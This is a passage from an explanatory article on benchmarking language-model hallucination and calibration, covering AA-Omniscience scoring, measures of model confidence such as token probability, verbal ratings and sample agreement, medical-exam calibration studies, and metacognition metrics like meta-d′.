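| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the closed rubric, the check lowered every model's accuracy. Because the score at L = 1 is accuracy minus the share of errors, the table also shows how many errors the check removed. GPT-5's errors fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. GPT-5 would still score lower with the check on a leaderboard that counts only accuracy.

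Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics encourage developers to adopt the check, because it then helps at every penalty. The table supports a slightly weaker claim. At L = 1, the check raises every model's score under the closed rubric too, so the penalty alone makes it worthwhile. At L = 0, the gain under the open rubric comes from a different procedure, in which the model never abstains. Stating the rule lets the model use whichever procedure suits the penalty. It also helped without any check, raising GPT-5's score at L = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when prompted to guess, so its closed-rubric accuracy understated what it could answer.

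Without the check, all four models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, even though the prompt stated the rule. They would have scored higher by declining every question. At L = 9, answering was worthwhile only above 90% confidence, but each model was right on fewer than 90% of the questions it answered.

Faulty questions may account for a little of this. Wei and colleagues estimated that 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. If so, a model that knew everything could lose 27 points on those questions at L = 9 and score 70 out of 100, compared with 97 at L = 0. A test that penalizes errors harshly therefore needs cleaner questions than one that measures only accuracy.

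Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so closed rubrics are closer to everyday use. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose won't add that errors lose nine points, so the model has to work out that a wrong answer could be dangerous. A closed-rubric test could measure this ability if its penalties matched the harm each error would do, though Kalai and colleagues consider such harms hard to assess. A good open-rubric score shows that a model can adjust its caution on request, but not how cautious it will be when nobody asks. Both kinds of test sort replies into right, wrong and abstained, which leaves out much of the middle ground, such as "I would guess...".

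### AA-Omniscience

The penalized test in the Intelligence Index is AA-Omniscience, which Jackson and colleagues developed at Artificial Analysis. Their prompt falls between an open and a closed rubric because it discloses that errors are worse than abstentions but not by how much. The penalty is one point, so a model should answer when its confidence is above 50%. A model that answered only above 90% would also be following the prompt, but its extra abstentions would lower its score.

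The original questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative publications, then revised or removed unclear ones. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed "remoteness of damage in contract law" to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because the answer depended on a detail of the source rather than on knowledge of the subject. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard. They warn that questions written by GPT-5 could favor OpenAI's models.

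The main result is a net score from −100 to 100. If a model gets c questions right and i wrong out of N,

net score = 100 × (c − i)/N.

Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = i/(N − c).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all the answers it gave. At launch in November 2025, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of 26%. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and about 49% wrong (81% of the remaining 61%). Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and about 22% wrong. Leaving out partial answers, 44% of GPT-5's answers were right, compared with 42% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's, so users had about the same reason to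 trust an answer from either model. The hallucination rates differ because Claude 4.5 Haiku declined far more of the questions it couldn't get right.

A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by answering almost nothing. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis list, at 1%. The net score gives no such advantage, since a model that declines every question scores zero.

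At launch, however, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the highest net score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of zero. Halving the penalty would also lower the threshold for answering from one half to one third, which makes sense only if users mind errors half as much as the current penalty implies.

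### Standings in November 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* standings with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. These standings predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

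The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so that share can be calculated from the published figures. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it got 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If its accuracy is c%, then c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54, so its accuracy is about 58.5% and it got about 4.5% of the questions wrong.

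| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 58.5% | 68% |
| Wrong | 4.5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | 93% | 76% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Score at L = 0 | 58.5 | 68 |
| Score at L = 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score at L = 3 | 45 | 2 |
| Score at L = 9 | 18 | −130 |

Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 or 10 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 or 18 more wrong ones. It scores higher if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point. Someone who can easily check each answer might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, but someone who has to rely on the answers should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon. The scores at other penalties are calculated from the answers the models gave, but either model might have abstained more or less often if the prompt had stated a different penalty.

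Two models that behave differently can also get the same net score when the penalty is one point. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on the older questions Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, up from its predecessor's 65.4%, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6%. Right and wrong answers therefore each rose by 1.8 percentage points, which left the net score unchanged, but at L = 3 Claude Fable 5.1 would have scored lower than its predecessor.

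OpenAI's models changed more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra therefore declined many more of the questions it couldn't answer. Knowing more does not by itself lower a model's hallucination rate. In the launch results, larger models tended to be more accurate, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

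Removing the easy questions lowered most models' scores, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable. The effect is probably small compared with the rise in the top score from 4.8 to 54, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the old set and 46 on the new one. Some of the answers in Claude Fable 5.1's results came from an older Claude model, because Anthropic's service passes it requests flagged as unsafe.

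AA-Omniscience has no forced-answer baseline, so its figures can't show whether Gemini 4 Carbon declined the right questions. The model would have scored higher by answering every question if more than half of the additional answers had been correct.

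## Asking the model how sure it is

AA-Omniscience records whether a model answered, not how sure it was. If a test also collects a confidence score for every answer, researchers can apply any threshold afterwards and see which answers the model would have kept. There are five main ways to get such a score, and the choice matters because one measure can pick out many of a model's errors while another, taken from the same reply, picks out almost none.

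### Five measures of confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these logits into probabilities:

P(y) = exp(L(y)) / Σ exp(L(z)),

where L(y) is the logit of token y and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Answer-token confidence is the probability of the token that states the answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. It costs nothing extra, because the model computes the probability anyway. It works badly for free text, where one answer has many wordings. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which would split the probability between them. It is also hard to interpret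 when a model reasons at length first, since the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes the letter.

Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states when asked, usually as a number from 0 to 100 or a phrase such as "somewhat high". The request can go in the same prompt as the question or in a follow-up. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few words.

To measure P(True), researchers show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability the model assigns to "true". This turns judging any free-text answer into a choice between two tokens, but it requires a second prompt.

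Before answering a question, a model can also predict whether it will get it right. Kadavath and colleagues call this P(IK), the probability that "I know". To train a model to estimate it, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the target was two thirds. They added an output to the model that gives the estimate as soon as the question ends. The method requires access to the model's internals and a supply of graded answers, but after training, each estimate takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write an answer.

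The method that needs no training is to ask the model "Do you know the answer?" and compare its reply with what it does when asked the question directly. The two can conflict. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but claimed not to know when the same question came after "Do you know the answer?" On another question, it admitted it didn't know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

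The last measure is agreement across repeated samples. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, had models answer each question several times with some randomness, then used another language model to reduce each reply to a short answer, so that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. If seven of ten answers are Paris, the confidence is 70%. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a confidence of 100%.

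| Measure | Extra cost per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token confidence | None | Token probabilities |
| Verbal confidence | A few words or a second prompt | Text only |
| P(True) | A second prompt | Token probabilities |
| P(IK), trained | One pass over the question, after training | The model's internals |
| "Do you know the answer?" | A short prompt | Text only |
| Agreement across samples | Several full answers, plus grouping them | Text only |

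Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) could not include Claude or Gemini in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* because neither company's API returned token probabilities when they chose their models in May 2024. They also considered repeated sampling too slow and expensive for a clinic.

### Temperature scaling

If a model's probabilities run too high, researchers can correct them without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax:

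P(y) = exp(L(y)/T) / Σ exp(L(z)/T).

A temperature T above 1 narrows the gaps between logits and makes the probabilities more even. Researchers choose the T that makes confidence match the success rate as closely as possible on questions with known answers, then use that T on new questions.

Suppose a model gives four options logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0. With a temperature of T = 1, the probabilities are 83%, 11%, 4% and 2%. With T = 2.5, they are 51%, 23%, 15% and 10%. If the model gets about half of such questions right, the second set is much better calibrated.

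Dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps the options in the same order, so the model's accuracy doesn't change. When there are only two options, as with P(True), confidence depends only on the gap between their logits, so answers to different questions also keep their order by confidence, and AUROC stays the same.

With more options, the order across questions can shift a little. For example, an answer at 88% with one alternative ranks below an answer at 95% with three equally likely alternatives. At T = 2.5 they fall to 69% and 63%, so the first ranks higher.

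Temperature scaling can therefore help a model like model C in the ten-question example, whose confidence was far too high but in the right order, but it can't help model B, which gave every answer the same confidence. Verbal confidence has no logits to divide, but researchers can do something similar by replacing each stated number with the success rate they observed at that number.

### What "mostly know" meant in 2022

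Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to act as assistants. The models had from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The multiple-choice questions came from several collections, including MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects. For the largest models, answer-token confidence was close to the actual success rate. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

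The result held only when the models saw lettered options and answered with a letter. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Showing the models twenty solved examples did not help. A model can be good at comparing concrete options and still be unable to tell that all of them are wrong.

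Kadavath and colleagues then used P(True) to ask the models to judge their own answers to trivia, arithmetic, programming and other questions. Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

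Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models than answers written by larger ones. One explanation is that a model gives answers that look plausible to it, so its own errors look plausible to it too.

P(IK) worked well on the kind of question the model had trained on. After training on trivia alone, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic. Its AUROC was only 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. Training on all of these tasks except the mathematics problems raised the AUROC to 0.85 on guessing the last word and 0.75 on the mathematics problems. The estimates were often badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, and mostly too low.

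So the "mostly" claim applied to base models given a suitable format, solved examples and, for P(IK), familiar kinds of question. People rarely use chatbots under those conditions.

### What post-training changed

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. They show it examples of good replies and then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models trained this way and found their answer-token confidence badly miscalibrated. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. They warned that heavier training might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

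*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated. However, their confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better, with average AUROC ranging from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate. Post-training had distorted the confidence scores without erasing the information in them. With only 20 graded questions, Plaut and colleagues could set a threshold for declining that raised scores when wrong answers lost one or two points.

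Comparing different chat models can't show how much of the miscalibration comes from post-training itself. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. They also ran the post-trained versions without the chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. The averages of their results are:

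| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68% | 0.06 |
| Post-trained, no chat template | 72% | 0.19 |
| Post-trained, with chat template | 73% | 0.22 |

Post-training therefore caused most of the loss of calibration, and the chat format added a little. Asking the models to state their confidence did not avoid the problem. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained ones in chat format. A model that gave 100% to every option would score 0.75, since three options in four are wrong. P(True) did better, with an average ECE of 0.10 for the base models and 0.29 for the post-trained ones in chat format.

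Part of the overconfidence comes from how the prompt presents the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. On average, the models' confidence was higher in the assistant's turn by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases such as "very high". The gap in stated percentages was 35 points for one version of Qwen3 but under 2 for the largest Llama model. Anyone who wants a better-calibrated rating from a chatbot can paste its answer into a new conversation as their own suggestion.

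Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why base models are calibrated. If a base model gives one answer to a certain kind of question 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, the model could predict its training text better by giving the answer a little less often. Training on prediction tends to make such easy improvements, provided the model can estimate in advance how likely it is to end up with each answer.

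This theory predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer briefly. Calibration may fail after reinforcement learning, which rewards something other than accurate prediction, or when a model reasons step by step and cannot predict where the reasoning will lead. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this using agreement across samples in models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found that only base models that replied with a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. They proved part of the argument and supported the rest with these experiments.

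### Confidence on medical exams

Researchers have often tested this on medical exams, partly because the questions have official answers and partly because a confident error could hurt someone. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), an early example, used US licensing questions. It reported that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

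That study used answer-token confidence, which patients and doctors never see. Bentegeac and colleagues compared it with stated confidence on 2,522 US licensing questions. They told nine models to give a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its letter. Accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Phi-3-Mini to 89% for GPT-4o, yet every model's typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100. The table gives the AUROC of each measure.

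| Model | Stated confidence | Answer-token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2-9b | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1-8b | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Llama 3.1-70b's stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the probability of the answer letter in the same reply distinguished them well. The token probabilities were also too high. GPT-4's were typically about 100%, so the useful information was in tiny differences near that value, as with model C.

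Bentegeac and colleagues also found the cut-off for each measure that best separated right answers from wrong ones. With token probability, 79% of GPT-4o's right answers and 13% of its wrong ones were above the cut-off. If GPT-4o had declined the questions below it, it would have answered about 72% of the questions with a selective accuracy of 98%. The best cut-off on stated confidence would have given lower coverage (about 62%) and lower selective accuracy (95%). The advantage of token probability shrank for small models on questions from mainland China, where token probability had an AUROC of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini.

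*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 questions from five specialties. These were 655 exam questions plus two rewordings of each, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Each model had to divide 100 percentage points among the four options. Average confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

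A model's average confidence is a poor guide to how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o was underconfident, with 74% of its answers right and an average confidence of 63%, while GPT-4 was overconfident, with 66% right and an average of 84%. But GPT-4o's confidence differed by only about five points between right and wrong answers, with a spread of about 15 points within each group, so a doctor could not have used it to decide which answers to check.

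Jaworski, Dolata and colleagues (2026) published every answer and rating in *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o*, so their results can be examined more closely. In August 2025, they used the ChatGPT website to give both models 120 gastroenterology questions from a Polish specialist exam and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 10. GPT-4o got 85.0% right and GPT-5 got 86.7%, and their average ratings were almost identical, at 9.43 and 9.40. The table compares these ratings with some of the results from Omar and colleagues.

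| Model and study | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Omar) | 74% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o (Omar) | 74% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 (Omar) | 66% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3-70B (Omar) | 63% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2-7B (Omar) | 46% | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o (Jaworski) | 85% | 9.46 out of 10 | 9.22 out of 10 |
| GPT-5 (Jaworski) | 87% | 9.48 out of 10 | 8.88 out of 10 |

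GPT-5's ratings carried some information. It rated 13 answers below 9, and six of those were wrong. If it had declined all 13, its selective accuracy would have risen from 87% to 91%. The same rule would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 85% to 87%. But GPT-5 gave a 9 or a 10 to ten of its 16 errors. These are small numbers, and two of the errors were on questions the exam board later voided. GPT-5 also ran with extended reasoning switched on, so the difference between the models could come from the newer model, the extra reasoning, or both.

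Calibration has improved in newer models too. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 questions each from MedMCQA, a large set of medical questions, with 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they showed it to the model in a second prompt and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100.

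| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Calibration also varied by subject. The average ECE was 0.041 on skin questions and 0.141 on social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Harder or more ambiguous questions might explain the difference, since Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty.

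These figures don't show whether confidence fell when the models were wrong. A model like model B, which always states its average accuracy, would have an ECE of about zero. An underconfident model can have an ECE of 0.10, so that score doesn't mean that at least one recommendation in ten is confidently wrong, contrary to what Boie and colleagues suggest.

### The rating scale

GPT-4o's confidence averaged 63% when Omar and colleagues had it divide 100 points among the options, but was typically above 90 when Bentegeac and colleagues asked it for a single rating. The two studies used different questions as well as different ways of asking. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested the effect of the scale directly on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA (which covers common misconceptions) and a set of school mathematics problems.

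On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the models used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and it was right on 85% of those questions. This clustering makes ECE unstable, because when nearly all the ratings are 90, 95 or 100, the result can depend on where the boundaries between confidence groups fall.

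Dai and Wang then changed the scale. Their main measure was meta-d′ divided by a matching measure of task performance, to adjust for how much a model knows. A value of 1 means the ratings use all the available information.

| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 60–100 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

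A scale from 0 to 20 worked best for every model. The gain over 0–100 was small, particularly for GPT-5.2, but switching requires no extra work. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 hurt much more than switching to 0–20 helped, because the models' ratings stayed bunched near the top instead of spreading over the new range as they should have. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range. The models seem to choose partly from a stock of familiar round numbers, whatever the scale means.

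Even so, the ratings did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the 0–100 scale, the AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, whereas none of the nine older models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested exceeded 0.70. The two studies used different questions, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure progress. But the older finding that stated confidence barely separates right from wrong answers should not be assumed to hold for current models without a new test.

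### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, the set of 2,500 expert-level questions, has tracked verbal confidence since it appeared in early 2025. Each model gives an answer and estimates its confidence in it. The leaderboard reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. Squaring gives large gaps more weight than they have in ECE. Model A in the ten-question example has an ECE of 0.11 and an RMS error of 0.12.

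The first models tested on *Humanity's Last Exam* answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 points. By August 2025, the top model on Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50. In late November 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39. The runner-up was less accurate, at 46.5%, but had an error of only 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had nearly the same accuracy as the runner-up, 46.4%, but an error of 51.

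Much of the fall in error since 2025 may not come from better self-assessment. A model that gives 94% confidence on every answer has an error of 84 points if it gets 10% of the questions right, and 39 points if it gets 55% right. The top model's figures fit this pattern, though other patterns of confidence could produce them too. The runner-up must have been more cautious, with an average confidence of at most 66.5%, because the RMS error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

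The exam also makes models look worse than they would on an ordinary set of questions. Its organisers accepted a short-answer question only if several leading models had got it wrong, so it favours questions that models tend to get wrong, much as SimpleQA does. Some of the official answers are also wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The organisers have since released corrected versions. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 80% of the questions correctly in one of these, a refined set of 1,000, which leaves much less room for the large calibration errors of 2025.

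## Separating self-knowledge from knowledge

Humanity's Last Exam illustrates that calibration error can fall simply because models get more questions right. To compare how well models know which questions they can't answer, researchers need a measure that doesn't mostly reflect their accuracy.

### Two invented models

Model D outputs a confidence of 95% with every answer. It gets 95% of an easy exam right and 70% of a hard one. Model E also gets 70% of the hard exam right, but its confidence is 90% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong.

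| Model and exam | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, easy exam | 95% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| D, hard exam | 70% | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| E, hard exam | 70% | 0.25 | 0.12 | 1 |

Model D behaves identically on both exams, yet its ECE and Brier score are much worse on the hard one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the formulas for a model with accuracy a that always states confidence q:

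ECE = |a − q|

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q).

If q is above 0.5, the Brier score improves steadily as accuracy rises. ECE does too, as long as the model is overconfident. On the hard exam, the Brier score at least ranks model E above model D. But comparing model D's easy exam with model E's hard one would make model D look better on both measures, even though model E's confidence identifies every error and model D's identifies none.

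Yang and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They compared small models with large ones, and models with and without extended reasoning, on five sets of questions. Larger gaps in accuracy went with larger gaps in ECE, with a correlation of −0.67. One of their remedies compares two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, typically 78% of the total. Another reweights one model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. Bringing model D's accuracy on the easy exam down to 70% would mean counting each wrong answer six times and each right answer about 0.74 times, which would raise its ECE to 0.25. After such adjustments, the model that had looked better calibrated often looked worse.

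Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports or model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They want every benchmark to report a calibration score beside its main score. But ECE would give a good score to any model that always states its average accuracy, and Brier scores would partly measure accuracy again.

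### Bias, sensitivity and efficiency

Psychologists also have to separate self-knowledge from knowledge when they study people. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) distinguish three properties of confidence ratings. Bias is a tendency to give high or low ratings regardless of performance. Sensitivity is another name for discrimination, which AUROC measures. Efficiency is sensitivity relative to a person's level of performance on the task.

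Efficiency matters because sensitivity depends on knowledge. Someone who guesses blindly between two options is right half the time by luck, and even perfect self-awareness would not help them tell which guesses were right. Having more evidence about the answer also gives them more evidence about whether their answer is right. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) confirmed this with data from human participants, finding that AUROC and four other unadjusted measures all rose substantially when the task was easier.

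The usual adjustment comes from signal detection theory, which describes choices between two alternatives. Suppose a model has to label sentences as positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of evidence for "positive", and that the amounts form one bell curve for positive sentences and another for negative ones. The model answers "positive" when the evidence passes a dividing line. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′:

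d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and F is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, then z(H) is about 1 and z(F) is about −1, so d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

An ideal observer would base its confidence on the same evidence, and would be surest about sentences far from the dividing line. Its d′ and dividing line therefore determine how well its ratings can separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ reverses this calculation. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the ratings the model actually gave. In symbols, researchers look for

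meta-d′ = the m that maximizes P(ratings | m, k),

where k stands for the cut-offs between confidence levels, fitted at the same time, and the dividing line keeps its observed position relative to d′. Efficiency is then

M-ratio = meta-d′/d′.

Dai and Wang used this ratio to compare rating scales. A ratio of 1 is ideal, while at 0.7 the ratings lose 30% of the evidence behind the answers. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gains information after answering.

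Servajean and Servajean measured this in three models on three two-choice tasks: deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 on 10,000 or 20,000 sentences per task.

| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
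| Sentiment | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral Medium | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral Medium | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
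| Missing "the" | Mistral Medium | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

DeepSeek's AUROC was 0.80 on sentiment and 0.57 on missing words, but its M-ratio was about 0.7 on both. It was much worse at finding missing words than at judging sentiment, but it used the evidence it had about equally well on both tasks. DeepSeek also had a higher AUROC on sentiment than Mistral had on speech or writing, but a lower M-ratio. Within a single task, the two measures mostly ranked the models the same way, so AUROC is most likely to mislead when people compare results from tasks of different difficulty.

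Rahnev found that the ratio slightly overcorrects, giving people somewhat lower scores on easier tasks. It also needs a lot of data. When Rahnev computed 17 measures separately from odd and even trials, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.86 with 100 trials but only 0.42 with 50.

### Open-ended questions

A question such as "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" doesn't offer two alternatives, so it has no hit rate (H) or false-alarm rate (F) from which to calculate d′. Researchers can instead treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives. Servajean and Servajean accept that this is possible but warn that doing so may violate the method's assumptions.

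*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) makes the stronger objection that d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, which forces their ratio close to 1. The remaining variation mostly reflects whether confidence varies more among right or wrong answers. In Cacioli's data, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a measure of that difference.

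Cacioli replaced the ratio with a measure adapted from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. It asks how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. If a share a of the answers is right, the uncertainty before seeing any ratings, in bits, is

H(r) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

H(r | c) is the average uncertainty left once the rating c is known. The measure is the share of uncertainty that the ratings remove:

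meta-I₂ᵣ = [H(r) − H(r | c)] / H(r).

Models A, B and C in the ten-question example each got six answers right, so H(r) is 0.97 bits. For model A, the five answers it rated 0.9 leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty each, and the three it rated 0.6 leave 0.92 each. The two it rated 0.2 leave none, because both are wrong. The weighted average is 0.64 bits, so model A's ratings remove 34% of the uncertainty. Model B's ratings remove none of it, and model C's remove all of it.

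This works for any kind of question and ignores bias, but it also ignores direction, so a model that was always surer of its wrong answers than of its right ones would get a perfect score. Small samples inflate the result, because some ratings will match the outcomes by luck. To correct for this, Cacioli shuffles the ratings among the answers many times and subtracts the average score of the shuffled ratings.

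### A finding that did not survive

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* tests four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperature settings, which control how random the answers are. The paper measures confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

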